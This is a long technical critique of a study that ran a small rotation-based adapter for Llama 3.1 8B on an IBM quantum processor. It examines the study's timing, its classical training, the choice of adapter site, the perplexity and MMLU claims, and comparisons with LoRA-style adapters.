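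The 156 qubits form a pattern of linked hexagons, with qubits at the corners and along the sides. Each qubit connects to at most three others, and a CZ gate works only between connected qubits. This restriction hardly affects the adapter, because each group needs just two neighboring qubits, but it would be inconvenient for a circuit that had to involve the whole chip.

### Sixty-four groups at a time

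Running one small circuit at a time would use only two qubits and leave nearly the whole chip idle, so the researchers run 64 side by side. A program uses the map of connections to pick 64 pairs that don't share a qubit. The compiler then combines the small circuits into a packed circuit on 128 qubits. Each shot gives a reading for each pair, and the ordinary computer sorts the readings by group.

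Sixteen packed circuits cover the whole adapter for one token, since 16 × 64 is 1,024. Using every qubit on the chip would allow at most 78 pairs per circuit and still require 14 packed circuits, so leaving some qubits idle adds only two circuits per token.

A packed circuit contains 192 CZ gates, three per pair, and has 23 steps instead of 19. Aizpurua and colleagues report that a single small circuit takes about 4 seconds at 8,192 shots. At that rate, running the 1,024 circuits for a token one after another would take more than an hour, but packing them reduced the time to 3 minutes and 6 seconds.

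### Four hours and 24 minutes

The researchers report that a full sequence took 1,328 circuits and about 4 hours and 24 minutes. They don't state how many tokens it had, but 16 packed circuits per token gives 1,328 / 16 = 83. The exact division supports this figure, and so does the reported time, since 83 tokens at the speed of the first would take 4 hours and 17 minutes.

The researchers' figures for SmolLM2 are less consistent. The researchers describe packing 72 pairs at a time, so that two circuits cover the 144 groups in a token. But a complete response of 129 tokens took 387 circuits, or three per token. Packing 64 pairs at a time would explain that number.

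The researchers' count of 83 tokens includes the user's question, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, and the model's reply. The question has to pass through the adapter because later tokens draw on the values of earlier ones. The total suggests that each token went through the quantum processor only once and that the ordinary computer kept the resulting values for later use, as language-model software normally does. Recalculating every earlier token at each step would have required many more circuits.

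Multiverse Computing wrote in its summary that each answer required "thousands of circuits". The run's 1,328 packed circuits contained 84,992 small circuits and produced about 696 million two-qubit measurements.

Very little of the time went into quantum gates. IBM's *Workload usage* gives a formula for estimating how long a job occupies the processor, which is about 2 seconds of preparation plus roughly 350 microseconds for each run of a circuit. Of those 350 microseconds, 250 are a pause between runs. Resetting a qubit doesn't always work perfectly, and IBM's *Qubit initialization* explains that a longer pause reduces the resulting errors. For 8,192 runs, the formula gives 4.9 seconds, reasonably close to the 4 seconds that the researchers report for one circuit.

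By the same formula, the shots for the full sequence should have taken only a little over an hour. Most of the remaining three hours and 20 minutes probably went into compiling circuits, sending them to the machine and collecting the results. Compiling alone takes considerable time, since new numbers have to be loaded for every token.

Faster repetition would therefore remove only part of the total time. IBM's online list of machines gives a rate of about 3.8 kHz for most Heron processors and more than 100 kHz for two Nighthawks. If these are circuit runs per second, a Nighthawk could finish all the shots in under two minutes. The other three hours and 20 minutes would remain unless Multiverse also sped up the rest of the process.

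The researchers reserved the processor for the entire run, in what IBM calls a session. This avoids queueing between tokens and, according to the researchers, keeps the qubits' calibration stable. A session counts as usage the whole time it is active, even when no circuit is running.

The system takes 3 minutes and 11 seconds to process each token, so a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 220 days. The researchers therefore scored perplexity by classical simulation.

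An ordinary chip can do the adapter's work almost instantly. Multiplying four numbers by a 4 × 4 matrix takes 16 multiplications, so all 1,024 groups take 16,384 per token. The value projection, which comes next, takes about 4.2 million. Even when the quantum processor does the rotations, the ordinary computer has to square and scale each group's four numbers beforehand, then take four square roots and rescale the results afterwards. This is about as much arithmetic as the rotation itself, not counting the work of compiling the circuits.

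## How the adapter was trained and placed

Multiverse's researchers trained the adapter entirely on ordinary computers. Live Science suggested otherwise, as did the French site Techno-Science.net, whose June article *Ce que donne une IA sur puce quantique est spectaculaire* (2026) described a model partly trained on a quantum computer.

### Why the quantum processor played no part in training

To improve a parameter, a training program calculates whether raising it slightly would make the predictions better or worse, and by how much. These slopes, one per parameter, make up the gradient. On an ordinary computer, backpropagation finds all the slopes together by working backwards from the prediction error through the layers, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model once more. It uses the intermediate values from running the model, which a quantum circuit can't supply because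 measuring a state destroys it.

The usual substitute on quantum hardware is the parameter-shift rule. For each angle $\theta$ in the circuit, the machine runs the circuit once with the angle turned up by a fixed amount and once with it turned down. In the simplest case the slope is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \tfrac12\Big[C\big(\theta + 90^\circ\big) - C\big(\theta - 90^\circ\big)\Big],$$

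where $C$ is the average of whatever the circuit measures. Suppose that $C = \cos\theta$ and the angle is 60 degrees. The two circuits give cos 150° = −0.87 and cos(−30°) = 0.87, and half the difference is −0.87, which is exactly the slope of the cosine at that point. The rule is exact, but it takes two circuits for every parameter, and each circuit needs many shots.

Bowles, Wierichs and Park (2023), in *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits*, calculated that a model with 1,000 parameters would need 200 trillion shots for a single pass through 1,000 training examples, with slopes accurate to 0.0001. This would take about six years at a million shots per second, which is nearly 500 times the rate at which the processor in San Sebastián ran a single Multiverse circuit.

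Multiverse's adapter would be easier to train this way than most circuits of its size, because each parameter affects only one block and the chip can run 64 blocks at once. A rotation of four numbers has six angles, so finding the slopes would take 12 circuits per block. The quantum processor took about three minutes to run the adapter for one token, so finding the slopes for one token would take about 37 minutes. At that speed, one pass through the two billion tokens of training text would take about 140,000 years.

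One good reason to train on the hardware anyway is that training might adjust the parameters to compensate for the machine's errors. Park, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers*, using a 12-qubit circuit that helped to recognize handwritten digits. Moving the last two of 20 training rounds onto an IBM processor brought no measurable gain in accuracy. Those two rounds were only two steps of a gradient-free search, so longer training on the chip might still help. Park and colleagues recommend training in simulation and using the hardware only for inference, as Multiverse did.

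Other groups also train circuits classically, but usually ones that an ordinary computer can't fully simulate. *Train on classical, deploy on quantum* (Recio-Armengol, Ahmed and Bowles, 2025) describes training circuits of up to a thousand qubits to generate new data. An ordinary computer can calculate the averages needed for training, but most experts believe it can't efficiently produce the data, so the finished model needs a quantum computer. *Classical Pre-Training of Large Shallow Parametrized Quantum Circuits through Pauli Propagation* (Monaco, Slim and colleagues, 2026) describes training 64-qubit circuits classically and then running them on an IBM processor. The paper notes that an ordinary computer can exactly reproduce a quantum model with fewer than about 30 qubits.

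Multiverse's circuits have only two qubits, which makes them easy to train on ordinary chips. Multiverse couldn't train a 64-qubit block this way because the program would have to store the whole rotation matrix.

### What the training rewarded

The training program adjusted the six numbers behind each rotation to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} + 2.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} .$$

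$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity uses the same logarithms, so the researchers trained the adapter for almost exactly what the WikiText test measures, though on different text.

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$ is the distillation term. In distillation, a model in training (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities of another model (the teacher). The text shows only which token came next, while the teacher also shows which other tokens would have been plausible. If $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $k$, the usual form of the term is

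$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

which is zero when the two agree completely. Before comparing them, the program evens out both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature, here 1.5. If a teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the evened-out values are 81% and 19%, so the less likely token counts for more.

The distillation term has little influence at these weights. Suppose the student gives the same two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the first is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.223 and the distillation term is 0.025, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.223 ≈ 0.449, of which distillation accounts for about half a percent.

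It isn't clear which model was the teacher for Llama. The researchers name only the original SmolLM2, which makes sense for their experiments on a compressed copy of that small model. It would make a poor teacher for Llama, which predicts text far better and uses a different vocabulary, so the two sets of probabilities don't line up. Perhaps the unmodified Llama served as its own teacher. In that case the distillation term would start at zero and then hold the adapted model close to the original. A larger Llama could have been the teacher instead, and some of the improvement would then have come from a better model. Or the researchers may have left the term out. Its weight is so small that the answer probably matters little to the score, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

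### Two billion tokens

The researchers took the training text from public collections. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, makes up 38%, English Wikipedia 22% and DCLM-Edu, another educational web selection, 20%. The remaining fifth is mostly conversations and instructions, along with 6% mathematics, 2% synthetic textbook material and a few question sets. The Wikipedia share is about 440 million tokens, which matters for the WikiText score because WikiText also consists of Wikipedia articles.

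The Llama adapter was trained on this text once. Each update used about 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or roughly half a million tokens, so training took about 3,800 updates. The researchers call 4,096 tokens the model's native context, meaning the longest text it can take in. Meta gives that limit as 128,000 tokens, and 4,096 is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.

The adapter had about 325,000 training tokens per parameter. It has too few parameters to memorize passages and can learn only broad regularities, such as the style of educational and encyclopedic writing.

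The frozen weights stayed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, while the adapter's parameters used a 64-bit format that keeps about 16. The adapter's parameters need the extra precision because training changes them in tiny steps. Near 0.2, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a change from 0.2 to 0.2001 would be rounded away. Even at 64 bits per parameter, the adapter takes up 49 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model.

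### Choosing the seventh value projection

Any of Llama's 224 weight matrices could take an adapter. The researchers describe a ranking of possible sites, which they worked out for the 210 matrices of SmolLM2. It combines four ingredients:

- how well the weight matrix suits rotations of small separate groups
- the size of the gradient before training, which shows how strongly the loss responds to the first small rotations
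- two measures that they call projection norm and captured energy, which seem to describe how much of the signal an adapter could influence
- a penalty for layers near either end of the model.

Value projections in layers 1 to 16 ranked near the top, as did two kinds of matrix in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The researchers don't publish the formula or the weight of each factor, so outsiders can't recompute the ranking without the code, which the researchers offer on request.

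For Llama, the researchers also profiled about 10 to 15 candidate layers in experiments that included removing layers and replacing weights with random numbers. Such experiments show how heavily a model depends on each part. Among these candidates, adapting several sites in the middle layers made WikiText perplexity worse, while adapting a few others, including the value projection in the 7th layer, improved it.

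The researchers credit the ranking with making a small adapter harmless or helpful. But the ranking favors a region where the adapter did harm at several sites, so the WikiText results must have helped determine where to place it.

It is surprising that a trained adapter can make the model worse, because training starts from the unaltered model and should keep only changes that lower the loss. An adapter that raises WikiText perplexity may have improved predictions on the training mixture at the expense of Wikipedia articles, or the profiling may have used short, rough training runs that hadn't converged. The researchers don't describe the runs in enough detail to tell.

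### Choosing and scoring on the same text

The researchers used WikiText perplexity to compare sites and also reported it as their main result. Differences between sites are partly luck, so the score of a site chosen for scoring well will tend to overstate how well it does on new text. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, it comes from choosing and scoring on the same data and doesn't require any training on that data.

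Suppose, as a made-up example, that 12 adapters have no real effect and that luck typically moves each one's perplexity up or down by 0.5%. If the results are independent, the best of the 12 will show an improvement of about 0.8% on average.

One source of luck can be the choice of test articles, but WikiText is long enough to keep this effect small. The reported improvement is 0.0142 in the average logarithm per word. Even if the two models' logarithms for a single word typically differed by 0.3, chance would shift the average over 200,000 words, slightly fewer than the usual test contains, by only about 0.0007. The true figure is higher because words in the same article aren't independent, but the choice of articles is unlikely to explain the whole result. Chance can matter more on benchmarks made up of separate questions, which are often much shorter. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) lowers the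 top model's score by more than one percentage point on seven of 14 leaderboards to correct for chance.

Training also involves chance, since a different order of the training text would produce a slightly different adapter. A longer test doesn't reduce this variation. The researchers report a single score for the Llama adapter, with no repeated runs to show how much it varies.

The size of the overestimate also depends on how many candidates were tried and how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied companies that test many private versions of a model and submit the best. They calculate that 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the scores are correlated. Multiverse's candidates shared all eight billion frozen weights, so their scores were probably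 somewhat correlated, which would make the overestimate smaller than in the made-up case. It would also be smaller if the 7th layer was one of the good sites but not the best.

A version with adapters at 192 sites, where the choice of site mattered much less, also lowered perplexity, so the improvement is probably real for WikiText. It is much less certain for other kinds of text, because the researchers picked a site that helps with Wikipedia articles after seeing others that don't.

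A held-out test would set some text aside until the site was chosen. WikiText is split into training, validation and test portions, so the researchers could have compared sites on the validation portion and scored only the chosen one on the test portion. They may have done this, but they don't specify which portion they used for profiling.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that would also work after training. Adapted to this case, it would keep the trained candidates as they are and randomly split the test articles into two halves, one for deciding which sites to favor and the other for scoring. Repeating this many times would average out the effect of any single split. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. It found that gains measured on the selection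 data were too high by an average of 10.8 percentage points for the smallest selection sets. A check on 64 unseen items removed the bias.

Choosing the site on one part of WikiText and scoring the adapter on another would help show whether the site was chosen by luck, but it would still test the adapter only on Wikipedia articles. To test it more broadly, the researchers would have to score it on news, fiction or computer code, none of which had influenced the choice of site.

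## The 1.4% improvement in perplexity

Aizpurua and colleagues report that adding the quantum adapter lowered the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on WikiText from 8.877 to 8.752. The difference is 0.125, or 1.41% of the original score. They also give the figure as 1.43%, apparently because they divided by the new score instead of the old one.

The effect on a single word is very small. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per word, in units called nats, and the change in this loss is

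$$\ln 8.877 - \ln 8.752 = 2.1835 - 2.1693 \approx 0.014 \text{ nats} \approx 0.020 \text{ bits}.$$

The figure in bits measures how far a program could compress text using the model's predictions. With the base model, 1,000 words of WikiText would take up about 3,150 bits, and with the adapter about 3,130. The 20 bits saved would hold two or three letters in an ordinary text file. Equivalently, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct word rises from 11.27% to 11.43%.

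Multiverse's two scores are comparable with each other because they come from the same test, but they mean little outside this comparison. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) gives the same unmodified Llama a lower score of 7.32 on WikiText-2, using llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. The score is lower because llama.cpp measures perplexity per token, while Multiverse's researchers measured it per word. The machine-learning writer Raschka lists other details that have to match for scores to be comparable, including how the text is cleaned up and how much earlier text the model sees.

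### What "reduced uncertainty" means

Live Science described the adapter as part of a method to "reduce uncertainty" in AI systems, and named perplexity as its measure of uncertainty. Lower perplexity means better predictions, but not necessarily more certain ones.

Suppose each word in a text is picked at random from the same two words, with equal probability. A model that gives each word a 50% probability has a perplexity of 2. A model that always gives one word 99% and the other 1% is much more certain, but it is wrong half the time and has a perplexity of about 10.

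Readers may also take "uncertainty" to mean how far they can trust a model's stated confidence, which researchers call calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. Researchers measure calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and checking how often each group is correct. Aizpurua and colleagues don't do this, so their results don't show whether the adapter makes Llama's confidence more reliable. The lower perplexity isn't enough to tell, because perplexity also depends on how much the model knows.

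### Where the score was computed

Multiverse Computing incorrectly wrote in its summary that perplexity improved "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU" (the quantum processor). In their methods, the researchers call computing perplexity for a large dataset on quantum hardware "prohibitively costly" and say they used simulation to study the effect of noise. They also label the 8.752 score noiseless, so an ordinary computer must have calculated it, because a real quantum processor always has noise.

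The timing supports the same conclusion. At about three minutes per token, the quantum processor would have needed more than a year to run the usual WikiText test, but the machine had opened less than seven months before the paper appeared.

Some of the confusion comes from the paper. In the caption to their table of Llama scores, the researchers write that all results use ibm_basquecountry. But the table includes an adapter that isn't a rotation, which the processor couldn't apply as a gate, and a rotation of all 4,096 numbers at once, which would need a 12-qubit circuit far too long for the machine. They also write in their discussion that the improvement was "verified on real quantum hardware".

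The researchers verified that the processor can run the adapter while the model generates text. The reported run had about 83 tokens, too few to detect a 1.4% change in perplexity. If the two models' log probabilities for a single token typically differed by 0.3, chance alone would shift the average over 83 tokens by about 0.03, more than twice the 0.014 that corresponds to the reported improvement.

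The nearest thing to a hardware score is 8.759, which the researchers got by simulating the processor's noise.

### Larger adapters

Aizpurua and colleagues also trained larger adapters for the same value projection, and small-block adapters for most of the model. This table gives all the scores without noise. The percentages are relative to 8.877.

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Perplexity | Reduction |
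|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.877 | – |
| Quantum adapter, one site | 6,144 | 8.752 | 1.41% |
| One rotation of all 4,096 numbers, with copied signs | 8.38 million | 8.618 | 2.92% |
| Unconstrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16.77 million | 8.585 | 3.29% |
| Small-block adapters at 192 sites | about 1.18 million | 8.393 | 5.45% |

The researchers don't give a parameter count for the last row. They adapted every weight matrix except the down-projections, which leaves six in each of the 32 layers. Each of these matrices takes 4,096 numbers as input, so each adapter has 6,144 parameters and the total is 1,179,648.

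Making the adapter larger at one site quickly brings diminishing returns. The full rotation has 1,365 times as many parameters as the quantum adapter but only about twice the effect. Spreading parameters across the model uses them much more efficiently. The 192 small-block adapters lowered perplexity more than the unconstrained matrix did, with a fourteenth as many parameters.

### "2,730 times fewer parameters"

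The researchers compare their adapter with the unconstrained matrix and conclude that it achieves roughly half the improvement with about 2,730 times fewer parameters. The share is closer to 43%, since 0.125 is 43% of 0.292. The 2,730 comes from dividing the number of entries in the large matrix by the number of parameters in the adapter:

$$\frac{4{,}096^2}{6{,}144} = \frac{16{,}777{,}216}{6{,}144} \approx 2{,}731 .$$

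Most of the parameters in the large matrix $M$ are redundant. The layer applies $M$ before the value projection $W_V$, so it multiplies its input by the product $W_V M$. This product has the same shape as $W_V$, 1,024 rows by 4,096 columns, or 4.19 million entries. The 16.77 million parameters in $M$ can affect the model only through those 4.19 million entries.

For example, suppose $W$ has two inputs and one output, so it is a row of two numbers. Multiplying it by a 2 × 2 matrix gives another row of two numbers. The matrix has four parameters, but training could have achieved the same result by changing the two numbers in $W$ directly.

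Training $W_V$ directly would therefore allow every change the unconstrained matrix allows, with a quarter of the parameters. Relative to that baseline, the ratio falls from 2,731 to 683.

Even a ratio of 683 is little evidence for the merits of rotations, because any small adapter looks efficient beside a very large one. The smallest LoRA at this site has 5,120 parameters, 819 times fewer than $W_V$.

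### The comparison with LoRA

Aizpurua and colleagues also argue that their result implicitly compares well with LoRA. They point out that an unconstrained matrix can do everything a LoRA at the same site can, and that the quantum adapter achieves a good part of that matrix's improvement with far fewer parameters.

The conclusion doesn't follow. At most, the unconstrained matrix indicates how well a very large LoRA might do. It doesn't show how many parameters a LoRA needs to reach 8.752. The researchers didn't train a rank-1 LoRA. It might score 8.80, in which case the rotations would be the better choice, or it might score 8.70 with 1,024 fewer parameters than the quantum adapter.

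The score of 8.585 isn't a strict limit either. An adapter that can represent more doesn't always predict new text better after training. In *LoFT* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on WikiText-2. Adjusting all the model's parameters gave the lowest perplexity on the training text, but the LoFT adapter did better on text held back for evaluation. This kind of overfitting is less likely with Multiverse's two billion tokens. The unconstrained matrix also can't reproduce everything the quantum adapter does, because the quantum adapter copies signs, which no fixed matrix can do.

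It is hard to guess which of the two small adapters would perform better, because they change the layer in different ways. A rank-1 LoRA computes one weighted sum of all 4,096 inputs, multiplies a fixed list of 1,024 numbers by that sum, and adds the result to the outputs. It can pick up only one pattern, but that pattern can involve the whole input. The quantum adapter makes 1,024 separate adjustments, each confined to four neighboring numbers.

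The evidence is mixed. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes training rank-1 LoRAs in every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, using worked solutions from a stronger model. On three reasoning benchmarks, these adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from training all the parameters. But Qiu and colleagues found that classical block rotations beat LoRA while using fewer than half as many parameters. Both experiments used adapters throughout the model, so neither shows what would happen with an adapter on a single value projection.

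### Adapters with a few thousand parameters or fewer

The adapter has only 6,144 parameters, compared with the model's eight billion, but researchers have trained classical adapters of that size and much smaller ones.

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, shrink LoRA by freezing its two thin matrices and training only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + B R A .$$

They derive $A$ and $B$ from the original weights, keeping the $r$ directions along which $W$ acts most strongly. $R$ then has $r^2$ parameters, however large $W$ is.

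They tested LoRA-XS on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, using six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. With $r = 8$ and four adapted matrices in each of 24 layers, LoRA-XS had 6,144 parameters, the same number as the quantum adapter. It averaged 86.25, compared with 88.17 when the whole model was trained. With 1,536 parameters, it averaged 84.27.

These counts leave out other training that helped the small adapters. The researchers also trained the output stage, which turns the model's numbers into an answer for each task. For three of the six tasks, they started from a model that had already learned a related task.

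VeRA, an earlier method, shares one pair of random frozen matrices among all layers and trains only lists of scaling factors. Bałazy and colleagues quote a score of 87.83 for it on the same tasks, with 61,000 trained parameters. VeRA with a rank of 256 would need 1,280 trained parameters for Llama's value projection alone.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) goes further with TinyLoRA. It starts from LoRA-XS but builds $R$ as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, so training only has to find the weights. Many matrices in the model can share the same weights, and the total can be as low as one trained parameter.

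Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 91% on the GSM8K word problems by training 13 parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and training favors the attempts that reach the right answer.

The size of this gain depends on the setup. In a second set of experiments, with different prompts and training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the jump from 76% may therefore come from learning how to present an answer. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly has to change its style.

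Gains were larger on harder tests. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.8% after training 6,272 (128 more than the quantum adapter has) and 55.2% after training the whole model. Training 6,272 classical parameters therefore gave 91% of the improvement from training the whole model.

These results don't prove that a tiny classical adapter would match Multiverse's result. Llama models responded less well than Qwen models in these experiments, needing about 500 parameters to reach 85% on GSM8K. More importantly, Multiverse trained its adapter to predict given text, and small adapters learn less from that kind of training. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen on given solutions instead of its own attempts, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

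### Wikipedia in the training text

The lower perplexity may come more from the training text than from the adapter's form, even if rotations suit the task well. English Wikipedia made up 22% of that text, so almost any small adapter trained on it might learn to predict WikiText's articles slightly better.

The researchers don't mention removing WikiText's test articles from the training text, though the adapter is too small to have memorized them.

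Training on similar text can greatly improve this score. In the *LoFT* experiments, ordinary LoRA adapters trained on WikiText-2 itself cut the perplexity of GPT-2 Large from 38.87 to 19.78. Multiverse used a much broader mixture, a far smaller adapter and a stronger model, so the effect should be much smaller, but the improvement to be explained is only 1.4%.

Perplexity can also fall without any Wikipedia in the training text. Multiverse used the Instruct version of Llama, and training for conversation tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, finetuned models typically have higher perplexity even when people prefer their answers. An adapter trained mostly on web pages and articles could lower perplexity by undoing a little of the conversational training.

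Brown and McIlroy (2025) saw something like this by accident in *Order Independence With Finetuning*. They trained LoRA adapters on multiple-choice questions and measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger Wikipedia collection, only to check that they hadn't damaged the model. For the conversational version of Llama 2 7B, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.9 with ordinary questions, and to 15.4 with a format that hides the order of the answers. For the version without conversational training, it rose slightly, from 12.66 to about 12.8. Brown and McIlroy suggest that their training may have undone some of the conversational training.

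Their adapters lowered perplexity by 7% to 10% without rotations or training on encyclopedia articles. Multiverse could check for the same effect by training its adapter with the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta released without conversational training. If perplexity hardly fell, most of the 1.4% improvement would probably have come from undoing Meta's conversational training.

Aizpurua and colleagues come close to this explanation when they discuss the 192-site version. They write that more adapted parameters "absorb additional fluency gains from the SFT corpus", meaning the training text. If so, some of the single adapter's gain presumably comes from that text too.

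Multiverse's controls don't address the issue. When the researchers replaced a trained rotation in the smaller model with random matrices, perplexity rose. This shows that training matters, but replacing a trained LoRA with random matrices would also have raised perplexity.

### How to isolate the effect of the rotation

To find out what the rotation contributes, the researchers would need to train several small adapters at the same value projection, on the same text and with the same loss, changing only the form of the adapter. Useful candidates include:

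| Adapter | Trained parameters | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 5,120 | whether a standard adapter gives the same gain |
| LoRA-XS with $r = 78$ | 6,084 | the same question at almost equal size |
| One scaling factor per input number | 4,096 | whether the gain requires mixing numbers at all |
| Unconstrained blocks of four | 16,384 | whether restricting the blocks to rotations helps or hurts |
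| The same rotations with their true signs | 6,144 | what copying the input signs costs |

If the rank-1 LoRA also lowered perplexity by about 1.4%, the gain would come from training on more text, and the rotations would be just one way to get it. If the rotations clearly outperformed all the alternatives of similar size, their form would explain part of the gain.

Each adapter would need its own learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters, because the best value depends on the adapter's size. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates for each size and averaged three runs. Repeated runs matter even more here because the adapters may differ by only a few thousandths of a nat. Training every adapter a second time on a mixture without Wikipedia would show how much of each gain depends on the overlap with WikiText.

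The whole comparison could run on ordinary computers. Training one small adapter on two billion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or about two days on a single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

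## The corrected answers and the benchmark scores

Besides measuring perplexity, Aizpurua and colleagues looked for questions that Llama 3.1 8B gets wrong on its own but right with the adapter. They present two, both from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

The astronomy question asks which of the jovian planets have rings. The jovian planets are Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, and the options are Neptune, Uranus, Saturn and "all of the above". The base model chose Saturn. With the adapter, the model correctly chose "all of the above".

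The biology question is about the result of gene flow, the spread of genes between populations when individuals move and breed. The base model chose disruption of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, in which a population's genetic makeup stays the same across generations. With the adapter, the model chose the expected answer, that the populations become more genetically alike.

The researchers report that the model also gave both correct answers when the quantum processor ran the adapter. They call the two questions representative but don't say how many others they found.

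### Recall or reasoning

Aizpurua and colleagues write that these questions require "long-range contextual reasoning rather than simple recall". This is doubtful for the astronomy question, which is seven words long. A student who remembers that at least two of the listed planets have rings can pick the right option. The biology question requires little more than knowing what gene flow does, which introductory textbooks explain.

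The researchers also describe MMLU as a test of expert-level scientific knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed it to measure what a model learned during its initial training on text (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Its 57 subjects include history, law and marketing as well as science, and range from elementary to professional level. Some questions do need several steps of reasoning, especially in mathematics.

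One way to look for such reasoning is to check whether a model does better when it works through a problem in writing. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared step-by-step answers with immediate ones for 14 models. On MMLU the two were almost equally accurate, except where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Such questions accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step work. The two questions about planets and genes involve no equations, so they are probably among the many that models answer mostly from memory.

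Another problem with the biology question is that the base model's "wrong" answer is also defensible, since textbooks list the absence of gene flow among the conditions for Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. The expected answer is better because it describes an effect specific to gene flow, whereas mutation and natural selection can also disrupt the equilibrium. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes several kinds of flaw in the exam, including unclear or overlapping options and incorrect answer keys.

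### Twenty attempts at each temperature

A program running a language model usually picks each token of an answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting, which evened out the probabilities in distillation, also controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of 1.0, the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it picks the most likely token more often. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

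To test whether the two corrected answers depended on greedy decoding, the researchers had each model answer each question 20 times at three temperatures. The last column of this table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, according to Fisher's exact test.

| Question | Temperature | Correct with adapter | Correct without | Gap in percentage points | Probability by chance |
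|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65 | 0.00007 |
| Astronomy | 0.7 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 25 | 0.20 |
| Astronomy | 1.0 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 25 | 0.20 |
| Biology | 0.2 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 65 | 0.00001 |
| Biology | 0.7 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25 | 0.19 |
| Biology | 1.0 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 | 0.51 |

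If both models are right about half the time, the gap between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points. A gap has to exceed about 31 points to be convincing. Only the two gaps at temperature 0.2 do, and the other four could easily be luck. Confirming a real gap of 25 points would take about 60 attempts per model.

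All six gaps favor the adapter, though. Across both questions at the two higher temperatures, the model answered correctly 43 times out of 80 with the adapter and 25 times out of 80 without it. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the adapter probably makes the right answers to these two questions more likely.

The change in the model's probabilities may still be small, because a low temperature exaggerates small preferences. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is choosing between two answer letters and gives the right one a probability of 45%. At temperature 0.2, it will choose that letter 27% of the time. If an adapter raises the probability to 55%, the model will choose it 73% of the time, so a 10-point change in probability becomes a 46-point change in how often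 the model answers correctly. This calculation is only a rough guide if the models wrote explanations before choosing.

The corrections are less reliable than Multiverse Computing implied when it wrote in its summary that the adapter "fixed errors". At temperature 1.0, the model with the adapter got the biology question wrong in 11 of 20 attempts, and the base model got it right in six.

The company is right that the two wins don't come from "a single lucky generation", as the resampling shows. But the researchers chose these two questions because they were wins, so resampling them can't show whether they are typical of the exam.

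The resampling included 120 answers with the adapter. In the run that the researchers timed, the quantum processor took over four hours per answer, so 120 answers would have taken about three weeks. The researchers don't say where they did the resampling, but they presumably simulated the adapter on an ordinary computer.

Aizpurua told Live Science, "you add something quantum and suddenly it answers correctly." If the resampling was simulated, the adapter's trained rotations improved the answers without any quantum hardware.

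### The benchmark totals

The base model gets roughly 4,300 MMLU questions wrong, so two corrected answers are very little evidence about overall performance. Aizpurua and colleagues also report total scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a short passage | 82.0% | 82.4% |
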